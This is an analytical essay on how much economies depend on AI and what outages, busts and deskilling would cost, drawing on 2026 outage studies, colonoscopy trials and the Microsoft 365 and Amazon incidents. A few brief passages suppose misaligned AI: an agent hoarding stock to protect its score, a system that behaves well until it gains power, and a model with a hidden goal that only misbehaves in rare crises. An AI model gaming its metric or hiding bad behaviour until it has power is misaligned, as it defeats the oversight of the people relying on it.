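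OpenAI is in a weaker position. Wray quotes a projection that its 2026 revenue would be roughly $12 billion, or 47% of its operating expenses of about $26 billion. At its November rate, OpenAI takes in that much in about three months, but its costs can grow too. According to Thoughtworks' *Is AI governance even the right conversation?*, it lost $1.22 for every dollar it earned in the first quarter of 2026.

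### What a bust would leave running

Suppose a data centre collects $60 million a year from customers, spends $30 million on power, staff and repairs, and owes its lenders $50 million a year. It has only $30 million left to pay them, so it goes bankrupt. The lenders can take it over and earn that $30 million themselves, so they have no reason to switch it off. They would shut it down only if it cost more to run than it earned. That could happen if revenue fell or if power prices jumped, since electricity makes up about half of a data centre's operating expenses, according to Storm.

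Wray argues that an AI bust would leave less behind than earlier busts did. The railways outlasted the companies that built them, and the fibre-optic cables of the dot-com years are still in use, but AI chips soon become obsolete. This matters a great deal to a lender who has to sell the chips but less to a hospital, because a chip with almost no resale value can still run the model the hospital uses. Data centres would lose capacity slowly as chips wore out, much as they would if chip production halted, but the chip factories would still be standing and could restart when orders came back.

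Demand for computing also held up during the sell-off. In the week its shares plunged, AMD reported that data-centre sales had more than doubled, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm, Pushing Nasdaq to Its Worst Session* (2026).

Storm's argument is also somewhat at odds with the idea of an AI-dependent economy. If AI adds little to productivity, investors may well lose their money, but few firms will struggle without it. If AI becomes essential, customers will pay much more rather than lose it, which makes it easier for providers to cover their costs. A bust caused by AI adding little to productivity is therefore less likely in an economy that depends on AI.

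It could still suffer both if providers could not charge for what they supplied. Storm expects Chinese competitors to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost. A price war could ruin the companies that provide AI even though their users depend on it. If several providers failed in the same month, and creditors argued over who controlled the servers, customers might lose service for weeks. Governments would have strong reasons to keep the servers running, as they had to rescue failing banks in 2008, but they would need the authority and the skilled staff to do it.

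AI could also cause a financial crisis even if it works as intended. Storm describes a fictional scenario by the analysis firm Citrini Research, set in June 2028, in which AI agents replace so many office workers that consumer spending collapses. Private credit and mortgages fail because borrowers have lost their incomes. Storm doubts that AI will destroy jobs on that scale, but Citrini's essay alarmed investors enough that American shares fell sharply in February 2026.

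### Why slow adoption would help

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take a very different view of AI from Storm's. They consider it transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They want a broad set of defences, of which AI alignment is only one, and they call resilience the most neglected. On this view, being prepared for either chips or agents to fail matters more than which fails first.

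Narayanan and Kapoor gave the reasoning in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI methods, the applications companies build with them, and the adoption of those applications each move at their own speed. A laboratory might improve a model within months, but a hospital might take years to reorganise its work around it. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) gives two of their reasons. Systems for predicting conditions such as sepsis have often failed in real hospitals, and self-driving cars took longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on roads.

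Slow adoption limits dependence because the old way of working survives longer. Suppose a country has 1,000 freight dispatchers and companies hand 50 of their jobs to AI each year. After five years, 750 dispatchers are still working, and many of the others could come back in an emergency. If companies instead hand over 300 jobs a year, only 100 dispatchers remain after three years, and the AI may not yet have faced a serious crisis.

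In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. If hospitals had taken that advice, they would have started to run short of specialists well before AI could do the whole job. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to make this mistake, though in this case hospitals mostly avoided it.

Agents would also gain power more slowly. A cautious wholesaler might let an agent draft orders, then place small ones, and let it run the whole warehouse only after a few good years. If the agent hoarded stock to protect its score, the wholesaler would probably notice while the orders were still small. Gradual trust is much less useful against the kind of system Christiano worries about, one that behaves well until it has enough power.

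Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by leading AI agents. Running a company is open-ended too, so firms may keep people in charge for some time. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve, and better results would weaken this part of their argument.

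### How well economies adapt

The war in the Middle East kept oil above $100 a barrel for much of 2026, and countries responded by drawing down reserves, finding other suppliers and using less. The IMF's deputy research director, Petya Koeva Brooks, told Reuters that world growth would have been 2.5% in 2026 without these measures, according to The Straits Times. The IMF forecast 3.1%. She added that the effect was fading as the war went on, which makes sense because reserves run out.

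Adaptation helped some countries far more than others. The IMF expected output to shrink by 16.7% in Kuwait, 16% in Iraq and 15.6% in Qatar, which had few other ways to export their oil and gas. The harm to an economy that lost its AI services would also depend on whether it had anything to use instead. A country that had kept its dispatchers would be much better placed than one that had not.

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity is normal. Electricity spread over decades, through cautious organisations and with plenty of time to write safety rules, yet rich countries now depend on it for almost everything. Slow adoption gives people time to build backups but doesn't ensure that they will. It might even make dependence harder to notice, because no single year's change looks alarming.

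Some evidence suggests that adoption is not so slow. The Census Bureau's figure for AI use and McKinsey's for agents at large companies both rose by more than a third in a year. The share of businesses in Ramp's payment data that pay for AI passed 50% around May 2026, according to Thoughtworks.

Kapoor and colleagues could reply that buying a tool is easier than reorganising a firm around AI, and that none of these surveys shows a firm that has reorganised. Better evidence against them would be that firms in essential industries were closing their manual control rooms or had stopped hiring trainees. McKinsey found that agents were still rare in manufacturing in mid-2026, though even a cautious firm may depend on suppliers that have automated much faster.

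## How much an economy loses when AI stops working

If a flood knocks out a data centre, or a government shuts down a misaligned AI system, people have to find another way to do the work the AI was doing. Whatever the cause, the economic loss depends on how much AI stops working and how easily something else can replace it. Economists have studied the same problem for inputs such as oil and electricity, and outages at AI companies now provide some direct evidence.

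### Why an industry's size can mislead

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a theorem about how trouble in one industry affects the whole economy. For small changes,

Percentage change in total output ≈ (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × percentage change in the industry's productivity

If an industry with sales worth 4% of GDP becomes 1% less productive, the economy loses about 0.04% of its output. This estimate comes from Hulten's theorem, which assumes efficient markets but requires no information about who supplies whom or how easily customers could switch to something else.

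By this measure, AI hardly matters yet. OpenAI's revenue of about $50 billion a year is less than 0.05% of world output.

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, explain why Hulten's theorem can badly underestimate the cost of large losses. Walmart and the electricity industry each have sales worth about 4% of American GDP, so the theorem implies that the same percentage loss in either would reduce GDP by the same amount. But a large loss of electricity would do more damage, because most businesses can't run without power, while Walmart's customers can shop elsewhere.

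The difference arises because buyers bid up the price of something hard to replace when it becomes scarce, so it takes a bigger share of their spending. Each further loss then does more damage. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, Baqaee and Farhi found that this effect raised the estimated cost from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output.

### Losing half of AI, or nearly all of it

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs firms use when the relative price of those inputs changes by 1%. If AI becomes 1% more expensive relative to labour, and firms respond by using 2% less AI per hour of labour, the elasticity is 2. It is zero for inputs that firms need in fixed proportions, such as cars and steering wheels.

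Now suppose AI makes up 5% of an economy's costs, and part of it disappears while everything else stays the same. If the elasticity is constant, output is

Y = [0.95 + 0.05 × A^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here Y is output and A is the amount of AI, both set to 1 before the loss, and σ is the elasticity. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = A^0.05. If the economy loses half its AI and σ is 0.2, the inner exponent is −4. Since 0.5 to the power of −4 is 16, the bracket comes to 0.95 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.75. Raising that to the power of −¼ gives 0.87, so output falls by 13%.

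| Share of AI lost | Fall in output, σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.8% | 13% |
| 90% | 6.7% | 11% | 31% | 79% |

For a 1% loss, the elasticity makes no visible difference, and Hulten's theorem works well. An economy could therefore get through many small AI shortages with little warning that a large one would do serious damage. At an elasticity of 0.2, losing half of AI raises its share of costs from 5% to 46%, so the next loss does much more harm.

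The 79% figure is not a forecast. Baqaee and Farhi cite studies that found short-run elasticities between inputs well below 1, and sometimes close to zero, but those studies were not about AI. The formula also implies that, at any elasticity of 1 or less, output falls to zero if AI disappears completely, even though the world managed without AI a few years ago.

The table also assumes that no workers move into the damaged industry. Baqaee and Farhi give a formula for the opposite extreme, in which workers can move freely. At an elasticity of 0.2, it implies that a 90% fall in AI's productivity would reduce output by about 25% rather than 79%, and a 50% fall would reduce it by 4.4% rather than 13%. Much of the damage therefore depends on whether people are available to do AI's work and still know how to do it.

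### How often AI services fail

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI, cloud and software providers between January 2025 and October 2026. It includes 709 disruptions, each lasting between 1 and 24 hours, to the services that 17 AI model companies provide to software developers. These disruptions lasted under four hours on average. At least one of the 17 companies was having such a disruption about one-seventh of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic were each having one roughly 5% of the time, though a disruption doesn't always stop the whole service.

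Companies gave no root cause in 95% of status reports. When they did give a cause for one of the 709 disruptions, it was a problem at a cloud supplier in 27% of cases, a change to software or settings in 20%, too much demand in 19%, a software bug in 15% and network routing in 14%. The absence of misaligned behaviour from these categories only modestly supports the view that fragile infrastructure is the likelier cause of collapse, because a misaligned system that stayed online wouldn't appear in a list of outages.

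Users are also reporting more trouble. The network-testing company Ookla counted days on which complaints about an AI app exceeded ten times their usual level. It found six across four major apps in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 a year later, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. Anthropic's Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Part of the increase must reflect growth, because a service with more users gets more complaints when it fails. ChatGPT, which already had a huge audience, had only two such days, and its typical daily complaint count fell by almost half between April 2025 and April 2026.

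Most of these failures affected one provider for a few hours. Baqaee and Farhi note that customers can generally switch between firms in the same industry much more easily than they can replace what the industry makes. An outage at OpenAI therefore causes a far smaller loss than a halt in all AI would, even for a firm that uses only OpenAI.

### Investors without ChatGPT

Stock markets record activity by the second, so researchers can see how trading changes when an AI service fails. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied American share trading during ChatGPT outages. According to Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, they found eight major outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours. Trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level during the outages.

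Trading began to fall about half an hour into a ChatGPT outage. Investors were probably using ChatGPT to digest information, because trading would have dropped at once if they had used it to place orders. Trading also fell more for companies that had just published news.

Ten per cent is a surprisingly large effect for a product that was less than a year old, and the estimate is based on only eight outages. Lin, one of the researchers, compared it with a power cut affecting 0.5% of American electricity customers, which earlier research had found to reduce share trading by 3% to 7% on its first full day. But the ChatGPT outages affected users everywhere, so the power cut reduced trading far more per person affected.

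*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) measured small investors' trading in 2,340 stocks during 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. It compared each five-minute interval with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. During the outages, small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%.

Both studies found that share prices moved less during outages, but the researchers explain this differently. Cheng and colleagues think fewer well-informed investors were trading. They also found that AI-assisted trading makes prices reflect company information better in the long run. Xiaoxue He thinks that ChatGPT leads small investors to similar conclusions, so they overreact together, and that their opinions vary more during an outage. The part of price movement common to stocks across the market fell by 27.5% during outages, and trading became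 slightly cheaper.

Both explanations could be right, since Cheng and colleagues found the strongest effects for companies whose shares were held largely by institutions that trade often. If He is right about small investors, sharing one AI model causes some harm while the model is working, and losing it for an afternoon makes the market calmer.

Some investors may have switched to another AI tool when ChatGPT failed, which would make the measured effects too small. A study by Runjing Lu, Yongxin Xu and Luka Vulicevic could help with this problem because it separates outages of only one of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from outages of several at once, according to LeCompte in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*. The study uses data from March 2023 to November 2025 to measure how share prices respond to news when AI is unavailable. If switching is common, that response should change much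 more when several tools are down than when only one is.

None of this is a large economic loss. Fewer people traded shares for a couple of hours, and they could trade the next day.

### Building with AI and running on it

Wu's study distinguishes using AI to build something from using AI to run it. It covers automated trading programs on Ethereum, a public digital ledger. The programs mostly profit from small price differences between exchanges. Because the ledger records new programs and every trade, Wu could check separately whether programmers kept releasing software and whether existing software kept working.

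On the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level. It was 82% the next day and 66% the day after. On the third day after the disruption, it rose to 123%, probably because programmers were finishing delayed work. Over the four days, releases were about 15% below normal, though the true drop could be anywhere from almost zero to about 30%. The same people released other kinds of software at close to the normal rate, so a general slowdown on the network probably doesn't explain the drop.

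Programs already running made about as many of these trades as usual. But programs' seizures of collateral from borrowers whose loans had become too risky fell to between a quarter and half of their normal level. These seizures come in bursts when prices move, and Wu could not establish whether the outages contributed to the fall.

It is unsurprising that the programs kept running. They have to act within milliseconds and a language model takes several seconds to answer, so they had never depended on AI while trading. The result is still useful, because much of today's AI use also consists of writing software that then runs without AI. A food wholesaler that used AI to write its ordering software would notice an outage when it next needed to change the software, while one whose AI agents place the orders would notice the same day. As firms move from AI-written software to agents, the same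 outage will cost them more, even if their spending on AI stays the same.

Italy had a longer but incomplete interruption. Its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late April. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covers more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares users in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain during the first four working days of the ban.

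Without ChatGPT, experienced programmers produced about as much as before overall, with small declines on routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, and the quality of their work rose too. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to errors they couldn't spot. AI models have become much better at programming since then, so losing access would probably help beginners less now, or not at all.

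Programmers also still had access to a lot of AI during the ban. They could use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, and some apparently got around the ban with software that hides a user's location. Four days was too short a time to show what programmers would have done if they had expected to lose AI permanently.

### Workers who kept their pace, and workers who waited

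The most encouraging evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2023), a study of one company's customer-support staff. An AI tool that suggested replies during customer chats raised the number of problems staff solved per hour by about 15% on average. The least skilled workers improved by 36%, and the most skilled did not improve.

The tool sometimes failed for minutes or hours, once in September 2020 because an engineer crashed it during a test. Workers who had used it for only a month went back to roughly their old pace during outages. After three months of use, workers stayed faster during outages than they had been before the tool arrived, which suggests that they had learned from its advice rather than simply come to depend on it. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* treats this as evidence that the tool had not deskilled the workforce.

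The estimates are noisy. Taken at face value, they imply that chats were shorter during outages than when the tool was working, perhaps because the questions happened to be easier then. Only workers who had followed the AI's suggestions closely from the start kept any extra speed during outages. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which studies how programmers acquire skill, calls the result an exception among studies that mostly measured people while they had AI help.

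These workers also had plenty of practice at answering customers unaided. They followed only 38% of the tool's suggestions on average, and on a normal day it offered none in 30% to 40% of chats. They would not have had this practice if an AI agent had handled whole conversations.

Office workers who rely on AI more heavily seem to cope less well. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to work without language models for four days and keep a diary. Most were students, and the others included a junior developer and an English teacher. Participants took longer over ordinary tasks, and some put work off until the study ended. Others accepted lower-quality work, such as less polished English in messages to a professor. The English teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime.

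The participants also found some benefits. They understood their work better when they had to reason it through, and it felt more like their own. A few asked colleagues for help, which they had been avoiding, and got better answers than the AI usually gave them.

The study's ten volunteers were chosen for their heavy use of AI, so their experience can't show how a typical worker would manage. The study may also understate the difficulty for heavy users, because people who can't work without AI are unlikely to volunteer to try. One student said she would not have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

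### Whether people lose the skill

In most of these cases, people coped partly because they still knew how to do the work. If using AI weakens that knowledge, an economy that loses AI could end up worse off than if it had never adopted it, because it would lose both the benefit of AI and some of the ability it had before.

The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews along with other research on AI in diagnosis. Doctors use colonoscopies to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. Before their clinics started using AI, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. After AI became routine, they found one in only 22.4% of patients when working without it, a drop of about a fifth.

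The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors to use AI at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some or all of the fall. Sánchez considers the fall a signal that needs confirming, and says the research so far doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are.

A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

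| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their results after they stopped using it were about the same as before they started, once the analysis adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors showed no clear change at any stage.

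This result is reassuring, but it doesn't firmly contradict the Polish one. For experienced doctors, the data are consistent with a fall from about 28% to 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. AI also hadn't measurably helped the experienced Norwegians, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after they stopped using AI.

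AI might even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at the work of six doctors and found that training with AI improved the quality of their later colonoscopies. With so few doctors, a couple of talented trainees could have produced the difference.

The colonoscopy results may also not apply to other jobs. A doctor with an AI assistant still holds the instrument and examines every patient, much as the support staff still answered every customer. Workers are probably most likely to lose skill in jobs where AI takes over the whole task, and these studies did not cover any such jobs.

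### A simulation of forgetting

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built a mathematical model of what might happen as people hand over more of their work. Human ability, H, runs from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. Ability changes over time as follows:

Rate of change of H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part represents learning. It shrinks as people delegate more, because they practice less, and when ability is very low, because people need some skill to build on. With the small number ε included, people can relearn from almost nothing, but very slowly. The second part represents forgetting, which speeds up with delegation. The rates α and β set how fast people learn and forget.

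In a second equation, people delegate more work to AI whenever it is better at the work than they are, and more still if everyone around them is delegating too. As their ability falls, AI's advantage grows, so they delegate even more.

Ability can therefore drop suddenly. Park and colleagues fitted α at 0.013 and β at 0.004 using school mathematics scores from 15 countries. With those values, people who always delegated half their tasks would settle at about 70% of full ability, and those who delegated three-quarters at about 14%.

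In the full simulation, average human ability drops most sharply when AI reaches about 85% of expert human ability. The average is 0.59 at that point and 0.16 once AI reaches 90%. Park and colleagues then tested what happens if AI sometimes fails. With AI at 90% and perfectly reliable, human ability settles at 0.127. If AI is unavailable a quarter of the time, people practice more and their ability settles at 0.346, 2.7 times as high.

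Planned practice has a similar effect. If a rule has people do 20% of their tasks without AI, ability settles at 0.305, compared with 0.159 without the rule. Park and colleagues report this as 92% more ability preserved, but it is still less than a third of full ability. Ability stayed above one half only under the strictest rule they tried, with 40% of tasks done without AI.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. In the main simulation, no employer keeps a specialist on for emergencies, and AI neither improves nor gets worse. New workers start at the average ability of existing ones, so a decline carries over to the next generation, although Park and colleagues got similar results when they changed this assumption.

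The evidence behind the forgetting rates is thin too. For medicine, Park and colleagues chose the rate that reproduces the fall in the Polish colonoscopy study, so the model doesn't independently support that study. For aviation, they treated 38% of pilots failing a test as a 38% loss of ability. The mathematics scores track internet use between 2003 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT existed, and many other things affected schools over those years.

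Park and colleagues say the threshold is a hypothesis and that nobody has observed it. They estimate from test scores that GPT-4 had already reached it in March 2023, though they think such scores may exaggerate what AI can do at work. The general idea that practice preserves skill is much better supported than any of the percentages.

### Why a few hours say little about months

Outages so far look more like the left side of the elasticity table than the right. When people lost access to an AI service, they mostly switched to another, waited, or did the work themselves. Each of these becomes harder if AI stays unavailable.

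Waiting works only if there is time to catch up. Suppose a food wholesaler receives 100 orders a day and can handle them all with AI, but its staff can manage only 60 without it. After one day without AI, it has a backlog of 40 orders. If it can then handle 110 a day, it catches up in four days. After 90 days without AI, the backlog is 3,600 orders, which would take almost a year to clear at the same rate, and by then customers would no longer want most of the food.

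Customers can switch to another AI provider only if it has spare computing capacity. If two AI companies of equal size each use 80% of their capacity and one fails, the other can take on a quarter of the failed company's work. Customers whose work it couldn't take on might hardly notice a short outage, because they could try again an hour later, but in a long one they would have to do without AI. If both companies failed, all of their customers would have to do without it.

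People also behave differently when they expect a service to come back. An investor can skip a trade, a student can send a clumsy email, and staff can work late for a week, though not for six months.

But a longer interruption also gives people time to adapt. Baqaee and Farhi point out that workers are harder to move between jobs over short periods than over long ones. In a few months, a firm could bring back retired staff, simplify its products or train new people if anyone was left to teach them. An outage might therefore do the most damage after several weeks, when stocks and overtime have run out but replacements aren't ready. No study of AI outages has measured the damage at that stage. Italy's ban lasted about four weeks, but the programmers' results cover only the first four working days.

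The studies also don't measure what happens when everyone loses AI at once. Most of them estimate the effect of an outage by comparing people who lost AI with people who didn't, or the day of the outage with a normal day just before it. During the Italian ban, a programmer in Milan could still work with colleagues in Paris who had ChatGPT, and their banks and food suppliers were operating normally. If AI stopped across a whole economy, the wholesaler's suppliers, hauliers and customers could all be short of staff in the same week, so it would be much harder to get help from any of them.

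Most of this evidence comes from a period when AI mainly gave advice. The outages that affected support staff date from around 2020, and the trading studies mostly cover 2023 and 2024. People who lose an AI adviser can usually still do their jobs. But if an AI agent that places a firm's orders stops working, the firm needs someone who knows which orders are outstanding, has permission to place new ones, and has placed orders recently enough to remember how.

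## Whether infrastructure failures spread and how long they last

The AI outages that researchers have studied lasted hours or days, so they can't show what happens after several weeks. Three infrastructure failures in 2026, none of which began with a misaligned AI system, provide a wider range of evidence. A software defect disrupted Microsoft 365 for almost a day. Drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the Gulf that were still partly offline six months later. The war in the Middle East cut off about 30% of the world's helium supply, which chip factories need.

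### A defect that waited three months

About 430 million people use Microsoft 365 for email, documents and meetings. They reach it through gateway servers, which pass each request to the right service. In July 2026 Microsoft began installing a defective fix on these servers. Under certain loads, tasks queued for the same resource and delayed each other until the server stopped responding.

Microsoft released the fix gradually over several weeks, and it then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, according to Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna's account in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Load tests had missed the defect, which was worse on newer hardware, because they used different traffic and mostly machines with fewer processor cores.

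Early on 12 November, an automatic system moved Microsoft Teams traffic onto the gateway that also serves Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was already offline. About 15 hours later, North American traffic reached its daily peak and servers began to fail. Lamanna blamed the missing capacity on an unrelated issue from the day before, but Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes it to planned maintenance. According to the report, the three conditions together were within normal limits and would have done no harm without the defect.

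When a server failed, the system sent its traffic to servers that still worked, which made them more likely to fail too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. ITPro applies that figure to the whole fleet, while El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) applies it to North America, so the worldwide share is uncertain.

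Barriers between the gateway's regions, and between the thousands of smaller units within them, should have contained the failure. They failed "due to a separate issue", which Lamanna did not explain, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*. The missing explanation is a serious gap in the public account, because the outage might have stayed regional without that issue.

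The outage fits Perrow's view that safety devices can interact in unexpected ways. Moving Teams to another gateway helped start the failure, and steering users away from broken servers spread it, although both measures normally prevent outages.

### How two harmless changes can overload a system

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If servers use a fraction u of their capacity, then lose a fraction c of that capacity while traffic grows by a fraction g, their new load is

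New load = u × (1 + g) ÷ (1 − c)

Suppose the servers start at 80% load. The 14% loss of capacity comes from the Microsoft outage, but the other numbers are invented.

| Change | Load on the remaining servers |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| 14% of capacity goes offline | 93% |
| Traffic grows by 8% | 86% |
| Both | just over 100% |

An operator who tested each change separately would find that the system could cope, but the changes together overload it. Any server that then fails leaves more work for the others.

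Microsoft's servers should have had enough capacity for both changes, but a defect, which the example leaves out, made them fail at a lower load than normal. If the servers in the example failed at 95% of capacity instead of 100%, the loss of capacity plus just over 2% more traffic would be enough to make them fail. Operators would still have seen some spare capacity on their screens.

The same arithmetic helps explain the slow recovery. With 80% of the servers down, the remaining 20% would face more than four times the traffic they could handle. A repaired server that rejoined them would fail again almost immediately. Engineers would have to bring back many servers together, hold back some of the traffic, or do both.

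### Why the repair took most of a day

At first the failure looked like a surge in traffic. About three hours after it began, Microsoft worked out that the real problem was the number of unavailable servers, according to El Cronista. Companies usually deal with a bad update by going back to the previous version, but Microsoft's tools for this could not quickly reverse a change from months earlier. Its automated recovery systems were not built for such a broad failure either, iTnews reports.

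Engineers wrote an update that restored the old code. They then had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and return it to use. They did this to large groups of servers, sometimes more than half a region at a time. The first working fix reached part of the system 15 hours after the outage began.

Microsoft dates the main disruption from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, almost 24 hours. Severity varied by region and time, and some people had partial or intermittent access, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), a consultant's summary of the final report.

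Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive could switch to another gateway and recovered sooner than Exchange Online, which could not. Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, so many people without email could still talk to colleagues.

Microsoft found that no business email was permanently lost, because messages waited in a queue. It had doubled the time its system keeps retrying delivery, from 24 hours to 48. Without the extension, the system might have started to stop retrying the earliest messages just as service returned. An outage only slightly longer than a system was designed for can turn a delay into a permanent loss.

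Microsoft plans to make its failure zones smaller and change how Teams traffic responds to problems, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026). Some of the work will continue into 2027, and some has no date yet. Smaller zones should limit the damage even from undiscovered defects, if the barriers between zones work.

### What people lost, and what $7 billion means

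The outage caused problems in more than 70 countries, and health systems were among the hardest hit. In Britain it affected hundreds of hospitals, GP practices and community services, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Hospitals cancelled some operations, some staff used paper records, and urgent referrals, including those for cancer, were disrupted. The outage also disrupted courts in Singapore and the Philippines and an online service that Japanese government employees use daily.

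It also disrupted some AI services. Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, lost features that depended on Exchange, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported errors in the tools that connect their models to Microsoft 365. The models were still running, but without access to a user's mailbox they could not help with the messages in it. A fault in ordinary office software can therefore stop an AI agent from being useful, even when the chips and data centres behind it are working.

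Microsoft said the cause was "not related to cyber or AI". It is not a neutral source, but its detailed account gives no reason to suspect an AI system.

Anderson Economic Group, an American consultancy, estimated that the outage cost about $7 billion. It assumed that most of the 430 million users suffered only inconvenience, according to Antena 3's *Las 18 horas de desconexión de Microsoft*. It counted up to 26 million users on Thursday and 51 million on Friday whose work was disrupted enough to cause economic losses. Friday's figure was probably higher because the outage began late in Europe's working day and after midnight in much of Asia.

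Those two numbers add up to 77 million lost user-days, so the estimate works out to roughly $91 each. That is plausible for a few hours of office work, but Patrick Anderson, who runs the firm, called the estimate a starting point and said the full extent was unknown. The total would be much lower if half as many people had lost work, or if most of them had caught up the following week.

Refunds to subscribers, which Antena 3 says could raise the total, would move money from Microsoft to its customers without destroying any more output. Anderson made the same point about insurance, which shifts the cost from users to insurers.

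Catching up, as described in the previous section, could also shrink the loss. Kevin Sylwester, an economist at Southern Illinois University, doubted that the outage would show up in economic data six months later if it remained an isolated event, according to SIU News' *SIU experts* (2026). Even without catching up, $7 billion is only about 2% of what the world produces in a day.

Losing electricity is much worse than losing Microsoft 365. Anderson's firm estimates that the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada caused $10.7 billion of direct losses in today's money, according to CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026). The blackout affected about 50 million people, so the loss was roughly $214 per person, compared with $16 per Microsoft 365 user. The comparison is crude because the two events differed in length and in whom they affected.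 But people without power had far fewer alternatives than people without Outlook, who could still use the telephone.

### CrowdStrike and the limits of gradual updates

The closest precedent is an outage in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers within 90 minutes (Semafor, *CrowdStrike’s IT outage costs companies over $5B*, 2024). Microsoft put the number at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines (Tech Report, *Microsoft’s Global Outage Hit 8.5 Million Devices*).

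The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest 500 American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, and that worldwide losses could reach $15 billion. The worldwide figure would be about $1,800 per affected computer. Many of the machines did essential jobs, such as checking in airline passengers, taking card payments or showing patient records. The number of machines or customers a failure reaches is a poor guide to the harm, because a single computer at an airport desk can hold up hundreds of people.

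Afterwards CrowdStrike promised better testing and staggered releases, in which an update reaches a few customers before everyone else. Staggering works well against a fault that crashes computers immediately, because the company can stop the release after the first few crashes. Microsoft had also released its July fix gradually, but the defect appeared only under a rare combination of conditions that arose months later, when the fix was already running everywhere.

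AI models could have the same problem. A provider that releases a new model to 1% of its customers first would quickly notice if the model gave nonsense answers. It would be much less likely to notice that the model behaves badly only during a bank run or a flood, because neither would probably happen during the trial. This is true whether the bad behavior comes from an ordinary bug or a misaligned goal.

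### Drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

In March 2026, drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and customers lost cloud services. Engineers could repair Microsoft's servers with new code because the machines were intact, but the drone strikes damaged buildings and equipment. A software update can't rebuild a burnt-out server hall or recover data whose only copy was inside it.

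Some of the sites were still offline in September and some data had been lost, so the failure easily lasted long enough to meet the time condition for a collapse. But customers weren't necessarily offline for as long as the sites were. A firm with a recent copy of its data in another country could restart there within hours or days, while a firm without one might be unable to recover its records even after Amazon reopened the site.

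How far the damage spread is less clear. Banks in the region had outages around the same time, and the UAE closed its stock exchanges, but their link to the strikes is disputed. A government under drone attack may close exchanges to prevent panic selling or to keep staff safe, even if every server is working. The case for a link would be stronger for a bank that lost service when a site was damaged and confirmed that it relied on that site.

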